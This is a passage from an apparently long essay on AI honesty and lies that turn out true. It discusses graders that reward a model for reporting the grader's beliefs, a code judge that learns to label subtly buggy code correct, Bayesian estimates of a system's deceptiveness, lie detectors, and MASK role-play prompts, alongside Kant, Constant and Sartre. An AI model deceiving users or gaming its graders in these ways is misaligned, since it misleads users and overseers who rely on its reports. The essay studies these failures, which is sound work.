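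The proof builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that performs nearly optimally across many circumstances must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. If the observations determine the answer to a question, an accurate model gives the true answer a probability of 1. A model that is close enough to accurate gives it more than 50%, so the true answer is the agent's best guess and therefore its honest answer. If such an agent lies, its statement is false, and output grading will mark it wrong.

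The chief executive example fails the information condition, and the referee who ignores his perfect linesmen fails the capability condition. A chatbot rewarded for users' approval may fail the environment condition, because its answer affects the reward by changing what the user thinks.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even in an agent that makes mistakes. Friedl and colleagues imagine a referee who trusts his linesmen and earns a reward for each decision that an infallible video review finds correct. He does best by always giving the answer he thinks is most likely to be correct. When the linesmen are wrong, his answer is false but still honest.

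Kalai and colleagues criticise the same incentive. Right-or-wrong scoring encourages an agent to state its best guess, however unlikely that guess is to be correct. Friedl and colleagues call stating that guess honest because they interpret a question as a request for the agent's best guess. But a user who asks when a bridge opened probably also wants to know whether the model has good evidence for its answer. If so, a confident guess misrepresents what the model knows.

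### When the grader can be wrong

Output grading compares statements with an answer key, which may contain errors. If the key includes a popular misconception, a model that knows better scores higher by repeating it than by answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a grader makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, the agent that earns the most reward will report the grader's beliefs instead of its own. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

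Problems can arise even if the grader makes no mistakes during training. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using only code they can check reliably. A model that reports whether the code is correct will give the same answers, and earn the same rewards, as one that predicts what the engineers would say. The two will differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineers to find, which the second model will label correct.

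Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee that it will produce the honest model if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and has no other way to choose between agents that perform equally well in training. The proof shows that such training could produce the second model, but not how likely this is. Having the same engineers test the finished model would not reveal which one they had, because they would mark the second model's answers as correct even on the code whose bugs they had missed.

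## What does such a case reveal about the system?

Models with the same score can behave differently in other settings, so what a true answer reveals about a system depends on how the system would have answered under other conditions.

### What each kind predicts

The predictions below follow from the definitions of the four kinds. Researchers have tested only parts of them.

| Kind | The system learns the fact | Someone rewords the question | The incentive changes |
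|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Keeps the right answer, now with good grounds | May give a different answer | Says "I don't know" more often if errors cost points |
| Unsound correct answer | Has better grounds for one answer, but the same method | Same answer | Little change unless someone rewards sound steps |
| True answer in a role, against the model's belief | Keeps the answer and now believes it | Same answer while the role lasts | States its false belief when the role ends |
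| Failed lie | Switches to a false answer | Same answer while the reason to mislead lasts | Makes an honest mistake when the reason to mislead disappears |

A lucky guess shows that the model will answer even when it doesn't know. If it picks at random from ten plausible years for the bridge, it will get about nine in ten similar questions wrong, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. More information should help. In Bronder's experiment, Qwen responded correctly to the evidence in all 33 cases where it had answered too early.

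A correct answer with faulty reasoning predicts failure on new problems only if that reasoning produced the answer. It predicts much less if the model had memorized the answer and generated the faulty reasoning to go with it.

Suppose a model gives a true answer, but a probe indicates that the model believes the answer is false. This mismatch predicts a later error only if the probe is right about the model's belief. If it is, a model that rejects a popular misconception while playing a scientist should repeat the misconception once the role ends.

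If an output is a failed lie, telling the system the truth should, oddly, make it output something false. Once someone tells the model that the deputy runs the company, it should give callers another name.

But that switch would not show how the model deceives. Smith and colleagues distinguish a conditioned response from tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. They imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned only that whining gets it outside. Similarly, a model might have learned to contradict its belief whenever a caller asks about the company. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the caller already has the correct name in writing. A tactical deceiver should then change its approach,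 while a model with a conditioned response would probably still give the wrong name.

### How much one failed lie should change the estimate

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive, meaning that it tries to deceive in 20% of the situations where it is under pressure to do so. Otherwise, it tries in only 1% of them. A tester puts it under pressure once and verifies an attempt to deceive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is deceptive is now

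(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69.

The attempt has raised the probability from 10% to about 69%.

Now suppose that the question was yes-or-no and the lie turned out to be true. If both kinds of system are wrong about 10% of such questions, a lie from either has a 10% chance of being true. Both terms in the calculation shrink by the same factor, and the result is still 69%:

(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

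In *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?*, Szutta (2024) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Neri Marsili. Pinocchio has 20 liras in his pocket and says that he doesn't have 15. His twin, Bucocchio, also believes that he has 20 and says the same thing, but some of his coins have fallen through a new hole in his pocket. The twins have the same disposition to lie, however many coins Bucocchio has left. Even an objectivist could accept this, since Szutta acknowledges that a liar's vice may also show in failed attempts.

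The truth of the statement does matter if the two kinds of system differ in how much they know. If deceptive systems were wrong about only 5% of the questions and the others were wrong about 10%, deceptive systems would less often tell a lie that turned out true. The probability that the system is deceptive would then be about 53% instead of 69%.

### Three objections

The calculation assumes the tester has verified that the system tried to deceive, which is doubtful given the difficulties with lie detectors. Suppose the tester relies instead on a detector that flags 95% of attempts to deceive and 2% of honest answers. Because of false alarms, a single flag then raises the probability that the system is deceptive to only about 44%.

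If the detector is imperfect, the truth of a flagged statement also affects how likely it is that the system is deceptive. When the system's beliefs are right 90% of the time, most honest answers are true and most lies are false, so a flagged statement is more likely to be a false alarm if it is true. The probability that the system is deceptive is about 65% if the flagged statement is false, but only about 17% if it is true. A failed lie is therefore as informative as an ordinary lie only when there is very strong evidence that the system tried to lie.

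A second objection is that one case is a small sample. The probability falls to about 25% if the verified attempt was the only one in 10 independent situations, and to about 4% if it was the only one in 20. A tester who reports one striking case without saying how many situations they tried has left out much of the evidence. The result also depends on the initial 10%, which is invented. Starting from 1%, one attempt in one situation would raise the probability to only about 17%.

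The third objection is that playing a role when prompted may not reflect a lasting disposition. If 90% of deceptive systems and 80% of the others would play a deceptive character on request, seeing a system do so raises the probability that it is deceptive from 10% to only about 11%.

Smith and colleagues give evidence that some models treat the prompts in MASK as fiction. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its character's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that nothing was wrong. The researchers also asked four Google models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Gemini also often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the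 MASK prompts.

These answers don't show what the models assumed while playing the part, because the question itself may have made them consider whether the scenario was real. Smith and colleagues therefore regard the evidence as provisional.

A model that misleads real callers whenever an operator asks it to may only be playing a role, with no aim of its own, but the callers still receive answers chosen to mislead them. A failed lie from such a model is evidence about how it responds to these instructions, and gives little reason to expect deception without them.

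### What better knowledge does to a lying system

System B, from the 1,000-question comparison, knows the right answer to 90% of the questions and lies on a random 10%. Suppose its knowledge improves but it keeps lying just as often.

| Beliefs that are correct | Honest errors | Lies that are false | Failed lies | Share of false statements that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
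| 95% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 1 | 92% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

If *a* is again the share of correct beliefs and *l* the share of lies, the last column is

*la* / (*la* + (1 − *l*)(1 − *a*)).

The second term in the denominator is the share of honest errors, which disappears as *a* approaches 1. At that limit, the 10 failed lies become effective ones, and every false statement is a lie. The system's score rises from 820 to 900, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement while the number of false lies rose from 90 to 100.

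A false statement from a more knowledgeable system is also stronger evidence of lying. When half of System B's false statements are honest mistakes, a single false statement is weak evidence of a lie, but if the system knew every answer, it would establish one.

The lying rate may not stay at 10% as assumed, because training that adds knowledge could also change how often a system lies. Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation between honesty and computing power, but they compared different models rather than following one model as it learned, so their result doesn't establish whether this happens.

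### Moral luck

If Gris had stayed with his cousins, Ibbieta could have made the same remark about the cemetery with the same aim, and the soldiers would not have found him there. Whether that difference should affect how we judge Ibbieta is a question of moral luck, a problem Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised in two papers in the 1970s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that the problem of moral luck arises from a conflict between two common views. One is that we should judge people only for what they can control. The other is that a murderer deserves more blame than someone who fires the same shot with the same intention but misses because the victim trips. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why the law should punish the unsuccessful criminal less, when he may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked".

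Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what a person is responsible for from how much blame they deserve. On his view, a murderer is responsible for a death and a would-be murderer isn't, but they are equally blameworthy. Similarly, if a liar's statement turns out to be true and the listener isn't misled, the liar is responsible for one less harm but is no less blameworthy.

Others explain the conflict by treating outcomes as evidence of intent. We rarely know exactly what someone intended, and a successful murder is some evidence of a serious plan. This gives little reason to be lenient about a failed lie, because the fact that the statement turned out to be true shows only that the liar was misinformed, not that he was half-hearted.

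Experiments support a version of that explanation. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people who compared two cases differing only in their outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. Someone reviewing a model's harmless failed lie on its own might therefore be more lenient than someone who saw it beside an identical lie that did damage.

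Williams thought that outcomes also matter to what we expect an agent to feel. He imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would expect the driver to feel something that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret. Someone who doesn't blame Ibbieta for Gris's capture could still expect him to feel agent-regret.

### Kant and Constant on the well-meant lie

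Benjamin Constant, a French political writer, held that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. A murderer who asks where our friend is hiding therefore has no right to an honest answer. Immanuel Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) that a "right to the truth" makes no sense, because it would make the truth of a statement depend on someone's will. Speakers can control whether a statement matches their belief (S with B), but not whether it matches the facts (S with T).

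Kant's own example contains a failed lie. A murderer asks whether his intended victim is in your house. You believe he is, but say he isn't. The victim has slipped out without your knowledge, so your statement is true. The murderer then leaves, meets him and kills him. Kant says the law could justly hold you responsible for the death, because if you had answered honestly, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

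That honest answer would have been false, so Kant is comparing an honest mistake that might have saved the victim with a lie that happened to be true and led to his death. Ibbieta faced much the same choice, since an honest answer would have sent the soldiers to the cousins' house, which Gris had already left. Icard and colleagues cite Kevin Sweeney's argument that Sartre based the story on Kant's examples.

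Philosophers usually take Kant to deny that luck in outcomes affects how much praise or blame someone deserves. Hartman disputes this in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*. In another of Kant's examples, a servant follows his master's order to tell a visitor that the master isn't at home. The master slips away and commits a serious crime, which the guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant holds the servant partly responsible for the crime, although the servant probably couldn't have foreseen it. Hartman leaves open whether Kant thought such results increase the amount of blame, and he finds it implausible that unforeseeable results could.

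On Hartman's reading of Kant, a wrongdoer is responsible for the bad results of a wrongful act but gets no credit for the good ones. In the chief executive example, the liar would therefore deserve no credit for the caller's learning the right name, whereas a grader who looked only at the answer would give the model full marks.

The asymmetry depends on the lie having been wrong, which Constant denied. If Constant is right that lying to a murderer is permissible, Kant's argument gives no reason to hold the liar responsible for an accident that follows. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, considers Kant's position indefensible but useful for understanding his philosophy of law.

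Kant also made the case harder than it had to be. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about the essay, Timmermann (2025) points out that Kant stipulates the speaker cannot avoid answering yes or no. Augustine had discussed a similar case and recommended saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out."

### Formal verdicts on *The Wall*

Icard and colleagues wrote these positions as logical rules and applied them to Ibbieta's two lies in their simplified version of the story. Their program keeps one list of what Ibbieta believes and another of what is true, and works out the consequences of each possible reply from both. A death counts as −4 and other harm to a person as −3.

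| Theory | Rule | "Madrid" (false) | "Cemetery" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism, after Kant | Never be dishonest, and never enable a killing | Wrong | Wrong |
| Principialism 1, after Constant | A lie is permissible if the listener doesn't deserve the truth | Permissible | Permissible |
| Principialism 2, after Constant | A lie is permissible if honesty would have worse expected results | Permissible | Permissible |
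| Expected-outcome consequentialism | Choose what the speaker believes will turn out best | Permissible | Permissible when judged alone |
| Actual-outcome consequentialism | Choose what does turn out best | Permissible | Wrong |

The lie that came out true is wrong under two of the five theories. Under deontologism, both this lie and the Madrid lie are wrong because they are dishonest. Under actual-outcome consequentialism, the lie that came out true is wrong because Gris died, not because it was dishonest. This is the only theory under which the outcomes change how the lies are judged.

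The program's verdict based on expected outcomes changes when it compares complete plans, including silence and escape. Under its rules, Ibbieta expects the soldiers to find the cemetery empty and harm him for lying, which scores −3. He expects a search of Madrid to give him time to escape, which scores 0, so the program selects only the Madrid plan. It rejects the cemetery lie whether or not the lie turns out to be true.

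A variant separates the two readings of Constant. Ibbieta now tells the cemetery lie to a good friend who isn't a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Gris. The lie is wrong under the first principle, because the friend hasn't lost his right to the truth, but permissible under the second, because honesty would do more harm.

The formal deontologism differs slightly from Kant's position. With both of its rules in force, it forbids everything Ibbieta could say, since he believes that an honest answer would lead the soldiers to Gris. Kant allowed the honest answer because he considered any harm it caused an accident. He also held liars responsible for the consequences of their lies, which would distinguish the cemetery lie from the Madrid one. But in the program, both are wrong simply because they are dishonest.

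The program would also misclassify lucky guesses. It treats anything missing from a speaker's beliefs as something the speaker thinks is false. If a model had no belief about when the bridge opened and correctly guessed 1911, the program would count the model as dishonest and put its answer in the same category as Ibbieta's cemetery lie.

### When only the answer matters

A caller who has to send a contract to the chief executive gets the right name from the failed lie, whereas an honest answer from the same outdated model would send the contract to the wrong person. The lie was the better answer for that caller, and the name would still be right if the caller learned of the attempted deception. Someone who judges by actual outcomes can praise the answer without approving of the system that gave it.

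This view is most convincing when the user asks only once or can easily check each answer. A user who can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors has little need to know what the model believed. But a user who plans to rely on the model again needs to know how it will answer next time.
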